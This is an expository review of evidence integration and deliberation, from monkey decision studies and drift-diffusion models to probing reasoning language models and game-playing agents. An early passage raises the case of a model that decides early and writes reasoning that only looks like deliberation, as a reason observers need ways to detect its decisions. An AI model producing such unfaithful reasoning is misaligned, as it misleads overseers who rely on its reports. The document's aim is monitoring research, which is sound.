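# Detecting evidence integration and deliberation inside sequential AI agents

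## Decisions in the brain and in artificial agents

Evidence integration means adding up successive pieces of evidence so that each one influences a final choice. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied it for decades in people and animals, mostly with simple tasks in which a subject watches a noisy display and picks one of two answers. They have mathematical models of how such choices unfold, recordings of brain cells whose activity resembles the models, and ways of estimating when a subject decides. Researchers now look for the same process in sequential AI agents, which are programs built on neural networks that take many steps, such as moves in a game or words on a page, before they finish a task.

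An agent may reach a decision before it acts or says so, and the practical question is whether an observer could detect this. A language model could settle on an answer early and still write paragraphs that read like deliberation, and a game-playing agent could choose a route several moves before its moves reveal it. Anyone who wants to stop a bad action in time, or to know whether written reasoning contributed to the answer, needs to know when the agent decided without relying on the agent's own report. Observers of artificial networks have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every unit and rerun the same trial as often as they like. However, their methods come largely from research on brains, as do many of the pitfalls.

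### The random-dot task

Much of the neuroscience is based on one experiment. A monkey fixes its gaze on a point while a cloud of dots flickers on a screen. Some of the dots move together towards one side and the rest jump to random places. The monkey reports which way the cloud is moving by looking at one of two targets. Experimenters set the difficulty by changing the *coherence* of the motion. *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)* (Shadlen and Newsome, 2001) defines coherence as the probability that a given dot moves with the signal instead of jumping to a random place. The direction is easy to see at 50% coherence, while at 0% there is no right answer and the monkey can only guess. At levels in between, a brief glimpse is unreliable, so a monkey will do better if it combines what it sees over time.

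Shadlen and Newsome recorded from single neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of cortex between the areas that process vision and those that move the eyes. Many LIP neurons fire while an animal prepares to look at one particular spot. The experimenters put one target on that spot and the other well away from it. As the monkey watched the dots, the neuron's firing rate began to predict which target the monkey would choose, and it did so more reliably the longer the motion lasted. The firing rate predicted the choice even on trials where the monkey was wrong, so it was not simply reflecting the stimulus. The response was also larger and began earlier when motion towards the neuron's target was stronger, which a simple command to move the eyes would not explain.

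These monkeys watched for a fixed period and then waited for a signal to respond, so there was no way to know when they had decided. In *Response of Neurons in the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman and Shadlen (2002) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready. Across 54 neurons in two animals, the mean reaction time for choices of the neuron's target fell from 824 milliseconds with no coherent motion to 409 milliseconds at the highest coherence, while accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect.

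*The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) reviews how the neurons fire while the monkey decides. For about 220 milliseconds after the motion starts, their average firing rate carries no information about the decision. Then, on trials where the monkey chooses the neuron's target, the rate ramps up, more steeply when the motion is stronger. Aligning the same trials to the eye movement and grouping them by reaction time shows that the average rate reaches a common level about 70 milliseconds before the eyes move, whether the monkey was quick or slow. When the monkey chooses the other target, the neurons tuned to that target appear to end the decision process.

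The natural interpretation of this classic finding is that LIP holds a running total of the evidence and that the monkey responds when the total is high enough. Neurons in MT, an upstream visual area, fire a brief initial burst and then keep a nearly constant rate for as long as the motion lasts, so they carry the momentary evidence, while LIP appears to carry its sum. However, the ramp in LIP is an average over many trials, and sudden jumps at different times on different trials could average to the same shape. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) acknowledge this possibility in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* but argue against that interpretation. Gold and Shadlen also leave open whether LIP does the adding or merely reflects a sum that another area computes.

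### The drift-diffusion model

Gold and Shadlen explain the underlying mathematics with a bag that holds two coins, a fair one and a trick one that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it until they are ready to say which it is. Each head adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 to a running total, and each tail adds log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223. They stop and answer "trick" if the total reaches +2.94, or "fair" if it reaches −2.94. The figure 2.94 is log(19), which keeps errors to about 5%. A decision takes 17 tosses if every toss lands heads, but roughly 130 on average with the trick coin.

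The running total is a *decision variable*, a number computed or decoded at each moment that indicates which option is favoured and how strongly. The stopping level is a *bound*, the level of the decision variable at which the decision-maker stops gathering evidence and chooses. No other procedure reaches the same error rates with fewer tosses on average.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, show that as the samples become smaller and more frequent, this procedure turns into the *drift-diffusion model*, the standard model of a choice between two options:

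dx = μ dt + σ dW

Here x is the decision variable, which starts at 0. The drift μ is the average evidence per unit of time in favour of the correct option. The term σ dW is random noise, which on its own would spread x by about σ√t after a time t. The process stops when x hits +A, the bound for the correct answer, or −A, the bound for the wrong one. Two formulas follow:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μA/σ²))

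mean decision time = (A/μ) · tanh(μA/σ²)

The function tanh grows in proportion to its argument while the argument is small and levels off at 1. The second formula follows from the first. The process ends at +A with probability P and at −A otherwise, so its average end point is A(2P − 1). Dividing this distance by the average speed, μ, gives the average time.

Suppose μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so the signal in each step is a tenth the size of the noise. A judgment from a single step would be right about 54% of the time. With the bound at A = 10, the first formula gives an accuracy of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and the second gives a mean decision time of 100 × tanh(1), or about 76 steps. With A = 5, accuracy is 73% and the mean decision time is about 23 steps. Halving the bound therefore cuts the decision time by more than two thirds and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

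| Drift μ | Bound A | Correct | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 76 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 98% | 193 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 98% | 48 |
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 100 |

The first three rows show the trade-off between speed and accuracy. When the bound is low, many trials hit the wrong bound by chance, because the noise outweighs the drift early on. After 25 steps the noise has typically spread x by 5, while the drift has moved it only 2.5. Both equal 10 after 100 steps, and from then on the drift is larger. In the rows with A = 10, the bound is fixed and the strength of the evidence varies. Stronger evidence makes choices both faster and more accurate, as in the monkeys.

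Stopping at a bound also uses time better than stopping at a fixed deadline. An observer who always watched for 76 steps and then went with the sign of x would be right 81% of the time, while the bounded process, which also averages 76 steps, is right 88% of the time. The fixed observer would need about 139 steps to match it. The bounded process is more efficient because it stops early when the evidence happens to be clear and runs longer when it is unclear.

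Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, made the model testable. They assumed that drift is proportional to motion strength and added a constant for the time taken by seeing and moving. These assumptions tie speed to accuracy. At the motion strength that gives 75% correct responses, the mean response time must lie 91% of the way from its fastest to its slowest value. The model's curves closely fitted the data from Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys. In experiments on people, the model also accounted for the effect of instructions to favour speed or accuracy.

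Researchers have since adapted the model, for instance by starting x nearer to one bound to represent a prior leaning, or by lowering the bounds over time to represent urgency. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and other road users. The models accounted for a range of behaviour but did not consistently outperform other kinds of model. A good fit to choices and timing is therefore weak evidence that a system adds up evidence internally.

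### Integration, deliberation, planning and commitment

Gold and Shadlen define a decision as "a deliberative process that results in the commitment to a categorical proposition". Shadlen and Kiani (2013), in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, also count planning as part of a decision. Treating deliberation, commitment and planning as a single process may do little harm when studying a monkey that is watching a cloud of dots. In artificial agents they can occur separately, and many disputes about whether a network "deliberates" or "plans" depend on which of them the researchers measured.

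Researchers usually measure evidence integration with the *integration kernel*, the weight that evidence at each position in a sequence has on the final choice, which they estimate by regression. A perfect adder with no bound has a flat kernel. If old evidence leaks away, late items weigh more. If the process stops at a bound, early items weigh more on average, because some of the later ones arrive after the choice.

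*Deliberation* is internal computation before commitment that can still change the choice. It does not require new evidence. For example, a chess player who studies an unchanged board for ten minutes and then switches from one move to another has deliberated.

*Planning* is more specific. It requires an agent to represent future actions, evaluate them, and use the result to guide its present action. A network might carry information about its next three moves simply because they are easy to predict from the position. This would not be a plan unless the network also evaluated those moves and used the result to guide its present move.

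*Commitment* is the point after which the preferred option no longer changes and further evidence no longer matters. Some studies identify it by the last change in the preferred option, others by the crossing of a bound, and others by when new evidence stops having an effect. These measures can give different times for the same trial. For example, an agent might prefer the same option at every step even though it would have switched if the evidence had favored another.

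An agent can integrate evidence, plan or commit to a choice without doing the other two. A program that averages sensor readings until a clock runs out integrates evidence, but it plans nothing and doesn't commit until the last reading. A program that plays from a book of chess openings picks its move without deliberating. An agent that acts on the first clue and ignores the others commits without integrating. An agent that has decided which box to push first may still be working out how to reach it, so planning can continue after one commitment and before the next.

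When an outside cue dictates when a subject responds, the subject may have committed to a choice at some other time (Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen, 2008). Experimenters can address this by giving the subject a separate way to report that it has finished deciding. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, monkeys first looked at a neutral blue target, which switched off the moving dots and marked the end of the decision without revealing the choice. They then made a second eye movement to show which direction they had chosen. AI agents seldom have a comparable way to report that they have finished deciding.

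### Ticks, layers and tokens

Measuring when an agent decides requires a unit to count. Brains run in continuous time, so experimenters count milliseconds. Artificial networks compute in discrete steps, and what counts as a step depends on how the network works.

A *recurrent* network keeps an internal state and repeatedly updates it from the previous state and the current input. Each update is a *tick*, and several ticks may occur per action. The recurrent agents that matter most here play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, and planning ahead helps. Because the agent's state carries over from one tick to the next, an observer can follow a preference as it forms within a single move and across the whole game, which makes this the closest of the three cases to the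 monkey's.

A chess network like the one in the engine Leela Chess Zero rates each legal move in a position. Engines normally combine such a network with a search program that tries out lines of play, but the network can also choose a move alone, in a single pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The layers are then the only steps in its decision. The network receives the whole board at the start, so it has no stream of evidence to integrate, but it may deliberate, in the sense that the favoured move may change from layer to layer.

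A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate text, its *chain of thought*, before it answers. It produces this text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The natural measure of time here is the number of tokens written. Each token also requires a full pass through the model's layers, so time can be measured in layers too, and a preference could in principle form within one token or over thousands. The text is also an unusual kind of evidence, because the model wrote it. Neither tokens nor layers correspond cleanly to milliseconds in a cortex, which limits how literally one can apply the neuroscience to these models.

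### Three ways of looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. To build one, researchers record the agent's activity at each tick, layer or token over many runs and label each record with a known fact, such as the move the agent eventually made. They train the classifier on some of the runs and test it on the others. When applied at each moment of a new run, the probe gives a running estimate of the agent's eventual choice, which is a candidate decision variable. Neuroscientists do much the same with neurons. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons at once and trained a classifier to predict the monkey's choice from 50-millisecond slices of their activity. A successful probe proves that the information is present, but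 not that the network uses it.

*Forced answering* means interrupting a model's reasoning and making it answer immediately, to measure its preference at that point. An experimenter truncates a finished chain of thought after, say, 200 tokens, adds a prompt for the final answer and records the response, then repeats this at 400 tokens, 600 and so on. If the answer stops changing a third of the way through, the remaining text may have done little to decide it. Gold and Shadlen describe similar experiments in monkeys, in which a pulse of current to the frontal eye field, a region that controls gaze, interrupted the monkey as it watched moving dots and forced an eye movement. The forced movement bent towards the target that the monkey would go on to choose, and it bent further when the motion was stronger or the viewing longer. At least in this task, an observer could therefore detect the monkey's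 leaning before the monkey acted on it. However, a leaning is less than a commitment, and a model's forced answer might not be the one it would have reached without the interruption.

Neither method of reading out a preference shows whether the activity it reads affects the choice. *Activation patching* tests this. Researchers run the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copy the internal activity at one place from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. If the output switches to that of the first run, the copied activity influences the decision. If the output doesn't change, the activity may be a by-product, or the network may also hold the same information elsewhere.

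## Testing from behaviour whether an agent integrates evidence

An agent that adds up evidence should become more accurate as it sees more of it. If it can choose when to answer, it should also answer sooner when the evidence is strong. Monkeys and people who watch the moving dots do both, which researchers have often taken as a sign of integration, but an agent that never adds up evidence can show the same patterns. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues demonstrated this in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (2020) by simulating two strategies that don't integrate evidence.

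### Two strategies that imitate integration

In *extrema detection*, the agent examines samples of evidence one at a time and acts on the first one that exceeds a threshold. It forgets every smaller sample and guesses if the evidence ends before any sample exceeds the threshold. In the *snapshot* strategy, the agent uses only one sample, taken at a random moment.

Both strategies become more accurate with longer viewing because they guess less often. Suppose that each sample has a 5% chance of exceeding an extrema detector's threshold, and that samples this large point to the correct option 90% of the time. After 10 samples, the agent has found one that exceeds the threshold on 40% of trials and guesses on the rest, so it is right 66% of the time. After 40 samples, it has found one on 87% of trials and is right 85% of the time. An experimenter who saw this increase could easily conclude,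 wrongly, that the agent was averaging out noise.

An extrema detector also answers sooner when the evidence is stronger. If stronger evidence raises the chance that a sample is large enough to trigger an answer from 5% to 20%, the average wait falls from 20 samples to 5. Stine and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to the mean response times of a simulated extrema detector, and the fitted model closely predicted the detector's accuracy. The snapshot strategy is easier to rule out in this setting, because the moment it samples does not depend on the strength of the evidence.

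Even a flat integration kernel does not prove that an agent integrates evidence. The kernel averages over trials, so it can be flat when the agent bases each choice on a single sample. If the snapshot is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence, each position determines the same share of choices and gets the same average weight. An extrema detector gives early samples more weight, but only slightly more if samples rarely cross its threshold. When each sample has a 1% chance of crossing, the tenth is 91% as likely as the first to determine the choice.

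The rival strategies can imitate integration because experimenters usually leave two quantities free. The first is the noise in each sample as the subject perceives it. Both rival strategies use little of the evidence, so they need less noisy samples to match an integrator's accuracy, and a modeller who can't measure the noise can assume it is that low. The second is the time the subject spends on seeing and moving. An extrema detector decides faster than an integrator, but a modeller can hide the difference by adding 50 to 150 milliseconds to this time.

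Stine and colleagues therefore constrained both the noise level and the time for seeing and moving. Six people judged moving dots, sometimes answering when they liked and sometimes watching for a duration the experimenters chose. The noise level estimated from the first kind of trial also had to explain the second. In a separate block, the motion was unmistakable and the subjects answered as fast as they could, which gave an estimate of the time for seeing and moving. Under these constraints, extrema detection failed at least one test for every subject. Perfect integration explained three people's data well. Two others seemed to integrate with a leak, losing old evidence with a time constant of just over 0.8 seconds, and no model explained the sixth person's data.

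More trials can also help distinguish the strategies. In simulations of free responding without the constraints, 120 trials were too few to strongly support either model in 181 of 200 data sets, while 12,000 trials were enough to identify the right model in all but one data set. Most artificial agents can easily complete that many trials, though it would be a lot to ask of a human volunteer.

### Trials on which the strategies disagree

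An experimenter who controls every sample can run a more direct test. Suppose positive samples favour option A, negative ones favour B, and an agent receives +1, +1, +1, +1, −3. The sum is +1, so an integrator chooses A. An extrema detector with a threshold of 2 ignores the first four samples and chooses B.

Moving the −3 to the front leaves the sum unchanged and separates some further possibilities:

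| Rule | −3 comes last | −3 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything | A | A |
| Act on the first sample of size 2 or more | B | B |
| Add, but lose 20% of the total before each new sample | B | A |
| Add, and stop when the total reaches +3 or −3 | A | B |
| Use one random sample | A on 80% of trials | A on 80% of trials |

The original order alone would not have distinguished a leaky integrator from an extrema detector. Real agents also misperceive samples and make slips, so the test requires many such trials to compare how often the agent chooses each option.

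In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to existing data from two monkeys, nine people and five rats. The monkeys judged a series of seven motion pulses, the people judged the tilt of 5 to 10 striped patterns, and the rats judged which of two sounds was louder. The largest sample and the total pointed in opposite directions on 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of the other's, which gave more than 1,800 informative trials per monkey. On these trials, both monkeys sided with the total more often than not, as did the people and the rats on theirs.

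To test the snapshot strategy, Hyafil and colleagues split each sequence into an early part and a late part. Suppose the early evidence strongly favours the right and the late evidence is neutral. An integrator will almost always choose right. A snapshot agent, which looks at only one part, picked at random, will choose right whenever it picks the early part and half the time when it picks the late one, or 75% overall. They plotted choices against every combination of early and late evidence, and found that choices mostly depended on the sum of the two, although the pattern was less clear in one monkey.

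Accuracy can also rule out a strategy if the experimenter knows how informative each sample is. If each sample points to the correct answer 60% of the time, an agent that uses one sample cannot be right more than 60% of the time, while an agent that follows the majority of five samples will be right 68% of the time. Eight of the nine people were more accurate than any snapshot strategy could be, and six were more accurate than the best possible extrema detector. The integration model fitted the choices of every animal and person better than the snapshot and extrema-detection models did.

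One of their tests failed to distinguish integration from extrema detection. They expected only large samples to influence an extrema detector, whereas small ones would also influence an integrator. But the extrema detectors that best fitted the monkeys' data were so noisy that even small samples often crossed the threshold, and simulations of the two strategies looked alike. This is a reason to simulate rival strategies before relying on a test to separate them.

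These tests are easier to run on artificial agents. An experimenter can write thousands of sequences in which the largest sample opposes the total, instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. The experimenter can also rerun a single trial with one sample changed and the agent's random seed fixed. If changing any one of several samples shifts the agent's preference on that trial, the agent did not rely on a snapshot.

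### What an integration kernel shows

The regression behind an integration kernel is:

y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + ε

Here xᵢ is the evidence at position i, such as +1 for option A and −1 for option B. The outcome y is the agent's final preference for A over B, b is a constant bias towards one option, and ε is the variation the evidence doesn't explain. The weights wᵢ form the kernel. With animals, y is usually just the choice, so the regression has to be logistic. A language model assigns a score to each possible answer, so y can be the difference between the scores for A and B, which carries more information than the choice alone.

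A flat kernel is ideal when the task is to count. A leak produces larger weights at the end of the kernel, which is called a *recency* profile. For example, the leaky integrator in the table would give its five samples weights of 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 and 1. A bound produces larger weights at the start, which is called a *primacy* profile.

However, neither profile is enough to identify its cause. In *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques*, Levi, Yates and colleagues (2018) had three people and two monkeys judge the overall direction of seven motion pulses. When the experimenters made the early pulses more informative on average, the subjects came to weight those pulses more. When the late pulses were more informative, they shifted their weighting to the late pulses. The experimenters did not tell them about either change. A primacy profile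 may therefore reflect a sensible adjustment to the task, without any bound.

The underlying difficulty is that a weight combines how strongly the agent took a sample in with how well it retained it. For a leaky integrator that sees T samples,

wᵢ ∝ gᵢ · exp(−(T − i)/τ)

where gᵢ is the weight given to the sample on arrival and τ is how long the memory lasts. The regression recovers only the product. An agent with a perfect memory that paid little attention at first would have the same kernel as one that paid full attention throughout and then forgot.

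### Counting letters

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) used kernels to test whether language models integrate evidence. They showed a model one letter per turn of a conversation and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. A running total that adds 1 for one target and subtracts 1 for the other solves the task exactly. They filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so the model always received the whole sequence. The model then answered either directly or after writing a chain of thought of up to 4,096 tokens. The conversation up to that point was the same in both cases, so any difference between the answers arose after the final letter.

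They tested seven models on sequences of 20 to 60 letters. As in the dot task, coherence set the difficulty. Here, coherence was the difference between the counts of the two target letters, divided by the total number of target letters. In the baseline condition, with 40 letters and a coherence of 0.10, one target appeared 22 times and the other 18. In another condition, about a fifth of the letters were distractors that the model had to ignore.

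The score for each answer was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Lower is better, a 50/50 guess scores 0.693, and confident errors score much worse. Direct answers stayed near 0.693 on average and were worse than that in all but the two easiest conditions. In the baseline condition, they scored worse than the 0.688 that an agent could get by looking at one random letter and ignoring the other 39, which would make it right 55% of the time. Direct answers also got worse as sequences grew longer, although the winning margin rose from two letters to six. Adding distractors did not make them worse.

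The kernels show that when the models answered directly, they gave little weight to most of the sequence, slightly more to the first letters, and much more to the last few. This uneven weighting was part of the problem. When the models reasoned first, their scores improved at every length and coherence, and the kernels became nearly flat. The kernels also became taller, but partly because the scores were more decisive, so the change in shape is better evidence.

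Xue and colleagues then tested whether practice would help. Models played ten games of 20 letters within one conversation, answering directly, and after each game were told only whether they had been right. Over the ten games, their answers became less accurate but more confident, as the probabilities from which they chose became more concentrated. The weight on the final letter also grew. Because the conversation lengthened with each game, the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of a longer context.

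The models were fairly small, using at most 12 billion parameters per token, and the letters came in separate turns. A larger model, or the same letters in a single prompt, might give a different kernel.

### Building a count or reading one out

Written reasoning could flatten the kernel in two ways. The model might have no usable count when the last letter arrives and construct one by going back over the letters. Or it might already hold a count internally, and the reasoning might only help it use that count in its answer. Xue and colleagues favour the first explanation.

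Xue and colleagues base their argument on *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model assigns a weight to each earlier token as it processes a new one. They recorded these weights in four models. When the models answered directly, the answer drew most heavily on the last letter. A model keeping a running count could have stored its latest total there, but the direct answers were close to guesses. After reasoning, the answer's attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the two ends of the sequence, even though the kernel was now nearly flat. The even weighting must therefore have come from something other than even attention to the letters when the model answered.

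Xue and colleagues' examples suggest that the model integrates evidence partly in its written chain of thought. Attention moves through the letters in order while the model writes out counts, and in one example it goes through them again as the model checks its work. The final answer then draws partly on the written counts.

This makes construction plausible but does not rule out the alternative. Xue and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations. They report that most other trials they inspected looked similar, but they did not measure how often the pattern occurs. Attention weights also do not establish that the written counts caused the answer. No one trained a probe to look for a running count in the model's activity before the reasoning began. A model could hold such a count, fail to use it in a direct answer, and still recount everything in text when allowed to. Xue and colleagues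 cite evidence that a production language model tracks a running character count to predict line breaks, so language models can learn to count internally.

Two proposed experiments could settle the matter. One would supply correct intermediate counts and compare their effect with that of uninformative text of the same length. The other would alter the counts in a model's own reasoning and test whether its answer changes accordingly.

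### When the agent chooses its evidence

In the letter task, every model gets the same evidence. Many agents have to collect their own, and they may do so badly even if they combine it well. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, used a game to separate the two skills. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, and the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some of them unavailable in any given round, and then says which one is biased. Each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one, relative to any other button, by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green divides them by 5. One green therefore outweighs two reds, so a player who only counts reds can choose the wrong button.

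The best possible strategy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games, and people found it in about 61%. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal observer would have been right given the evidence each player collected. The player's shortfall from this figure is the loss from poor inference, and the gap between this figure and 67.8% is the loss from poor sampling. Across eight models, raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched or exceeded people at inference, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

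They fitted a single memory parameter, β, instead of a free weight for each position. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has a weight of exp(−βk), so old evidence fades. When β is negative, early evidence dominates, and when β is 0, all evidence counts equally. Extended reasoning generally moved β towards 0. This agrees with the flatter kernels in the letter task and extends the result to larger models and to evidence of unequal strength.

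However, the accuracy of inference depended heavily on another parameter, which measures how firmly the final choice follows the accumulated evidence. Differences in this parameter alone accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss across the language models. Reasoning may therefore help models act on the accumulated evidence as well as accumulate it. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these effects, because a model that accumulates evidence poorly could make the same choices as one that accumulates it well but doesn't act on it.

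### Reasoning length as a response time

Response times helped Stine and colleagues distinguish strategies that accuracy alone could not. For a reasoning model, the obvious counterpart is the number of tokens in its chain of thought. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* that this number predicts how long people take on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and reached 0.97 across the seven tasks. The second figure is based on only seven task averages.

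A correlation of this kind could arise without any shared process. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning of the model gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed it altogether. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to write more about problems that look hard, whether or not the extra text helps.

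Hu and Wang defend the correlation, though on narrower grounds. They tested two models at low, medium and high effort settings and found that token counts tracked human response times almost equally well at each. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. Their stronger evidence is that harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as those with three numbers instead of two, produced more tokens than easier versions in 47 of 48 comparisons. They conclude that models learn during training how much to write for each kind of problem, which is compatible with much of what Vankov and colleagues say.

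The match also varies between tasks. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked people and models which of two explanations better fitted a short story. He controlled for item length, because longer items take longer to read, and found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. A model that was told to think step by step, but not trained to do so, reached 0.20, which did not differ significantly from DeepSeek-R1's result. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence between reasoning length and human response times for judgments about made-up words.

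Whether the length of a chain of thought helps detect integration depends mainly on what makes it longer. In the dot task, response times are useful because they depend on the strength of the evidence. In the letter task, Xue and colleagues found that reasoning length grew markedly with the number of letters in every model and fell only weakly as coherence rose. A model that goes through the whole list regardless of the margin would be expected to show this pattern. The model has every letter before it starts to write, and the task requires a full count, so it gains little from stopping early and the length of its reasoning mostly reflects how much material it has to go over.

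Longer reasoning does not reliably help more, either. In the button game, gpt-oss-20b at high effort wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 when making its final choice, yet reasoning helped the final choice more. Token counts can still show which problems a given model writes most about, but not that the evidence was finely balanced or that the model was undecided for as long as it wrote.

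## Reading a running preference from internal activity

An observer could not tell from behaviour in the button game whether an agent had accumulated evidence poorly or had failed to act on it. Reading the agent's preference while evidence is still arriving could begin to distinguish the two. Neuroscientists developed a method for doing this in monkeys, and it works on artificial networks with few changes.

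### How to decode a decision variable

Researchers record the activity of every unit at each moment of many trials and train a probe to predict the subject's final choice. The usual probe is a logistic classifier, which gives each unit a weight and adds up the weighted activity:

DV(t) = log [P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢrᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is the activity of unit i at time t, βᵢ is its weight and β₀ is a constant. The total, DV, is the decoded decision variable. A positive value predicts option A and a negative one predicts B. DV is the log odds of A, so adding 1 to DV multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A DV of 0 means the two options are equally likely, 1 corresponds to a 73% probability of A, and 3 to 95%.

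Testing on held-back trials is essential because a classifier that weighs hundreds of units can easily fit chance patterns in the training trials. In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) trained their classifier on 90% of the trials in each session and tested it on the other 10%. They also penalised large weights to discourage overfitting.

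Researchers can use a classifier that passes this test to follow a single trial from moment to moment. Suppose β₀ is 0 and two units have weights of 0.8 and −0.5. If their activities, measured relative to their averages, are 1.5 and −0.4, the decision variable is 1.4 and the classifier gives A a probability of 80%. If the activities later become 0.2 and 1.0, the decision variable falls to −0.34 and the probability of A falls to 42%. Because the decision variable has changed sign, researchers would count this as a candidate *change of mind*.

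Researchers also have to choose which moments to train on. A classifier trained separately for each moment will find whatever information about the choice is present then, in whatever form. A single classifier trained at the moment of response detects only activity that resembles what occurs then, so it could miss an early preference that the network encodes differently. *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time* (Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues, 2021) compared separate classifiers for each moment with a single classifier for each phase of the trial. The two approaches did almost equally well while monkeys watched moving dots, but the separate classifiers did better once the monkeys began to move, when the neural code for the choice was changing quickly.

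The decoder's training trials need not involve a real choice. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, trained a decoder on trials with only one viable target, then applied it to trials where the monkey could choose freely. Most free choices looked quick and unwavering, and some reversed. On other trials, the monkey was slow to form a clear plan, a delay that counting sign changes in the decoder's output would miss.

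### Checking the decoder in monkeys

Kiani and colleagues had to rule out the possibility that a sign change in the decoded decision variable was recording noise, unrelated to the monkey's preference. They recorded 100 to 250 units at once in the prearcuate gyrus, a region of frontal cortex, while two monkeys watched 800 milliseconds of moving dots, waited through a delay and answered at a cue. Just before the cue, the classifier predicted 86% of choices from all the units, compared with 56% from the average single unit. On most trials the decision variable settled on one side and stayed there, but on a minority it changed sign.

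Kiani and colleagues' main check used the length of the delay, which varied unpredictably. Short and long trials are identical until the first possible cue, so choices on short trials show what the monkey would have chosen if a long trial had ended early. The classifier predicted 76% of choices at the shortest delays and 87% at the longest. The sign of the decision variable partway through a long delay therefore indicated the monkey's preference at that moment, though imperfectly. They could not run the same check on reversals during the motion, because the motion always lasted 800 milliseconds.

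They also looked for three patterns they expected from earlier research on changes of mind. Reversals should be rarer when the motion is strong, should usually go from the wrong answer to the right one, and should become rarer as the delay goes on. All three held, but a noisy decoder could produce the same patterns. Suppose a monkey settles on an answer at once, never wavers, and is right 90% of the time. If the early recordings are so noisy that the classifier's first reading is right only 60% of the time, while its last is right 90% of the time, apparent switches from wrong to right must outnumber those from right to wrong by 30 in every 100 trials. Apparent reversals would also be rarer with strong motion if strong motion produced a clearer signal. The short-delay trials are therefore the better evidence.

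Peixoto and colleagues made a more direct check by decoding during the trial. They recorded from areas that prepare and control arm movements, updated the decision variable every 10 milliseconds, and switched off the dots as soon as the variable reached a preset value between 0.5 and 5. The monkey then had to answer immediately. In both monkeys, the share of choices that matched the decoder's prediction differed from the predicted probability by less than 2 percentage points on average. Readings taken more than 100 milliseconds before the dots went off predicted the choice less well, so the decoder was following a preference that changed quickly.

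They then set the system to stop the dots after a reversal that met fixed criteria for size and duration. This detected 2,712 candidate changes of mind, and corrections outnumbered errors by more than two to one. In one monkey, choices after a reversal matched the predicted probabilities to within about 4 percentage points. In the other, the average gap was 9 points, and the decoder was right less often than its readings predicted. Reversals evidently affected this monkey's choices in a way the latest reading didn't capture.

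A decoder can also predict choices from activity that merely reflects the stimulus, because on easy trials the stimulus almost determines the choice. Peixoto and colleagues found that the motion on the screen predicted 74.5% of one monkey's choices and 71.5% of the other's. Adding the average decision variable for that motion strength and time raised these figures by 2 to 3 percentage points, while adding the decision variable's value on the individual trial raised them by more than 10. Most of the decoder's contribution was therefore specific to the trial.

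In a last experiment, they added a weak pulse of motion when the decision variable reached a chosen level. The pulse had less effect on both the decision variable and the choice when the variable was already high and when the trial had gone on longer. One would expect this if the monkeys stopped gathering evidence at a bound that fell over time.

### Where changes of mind come from

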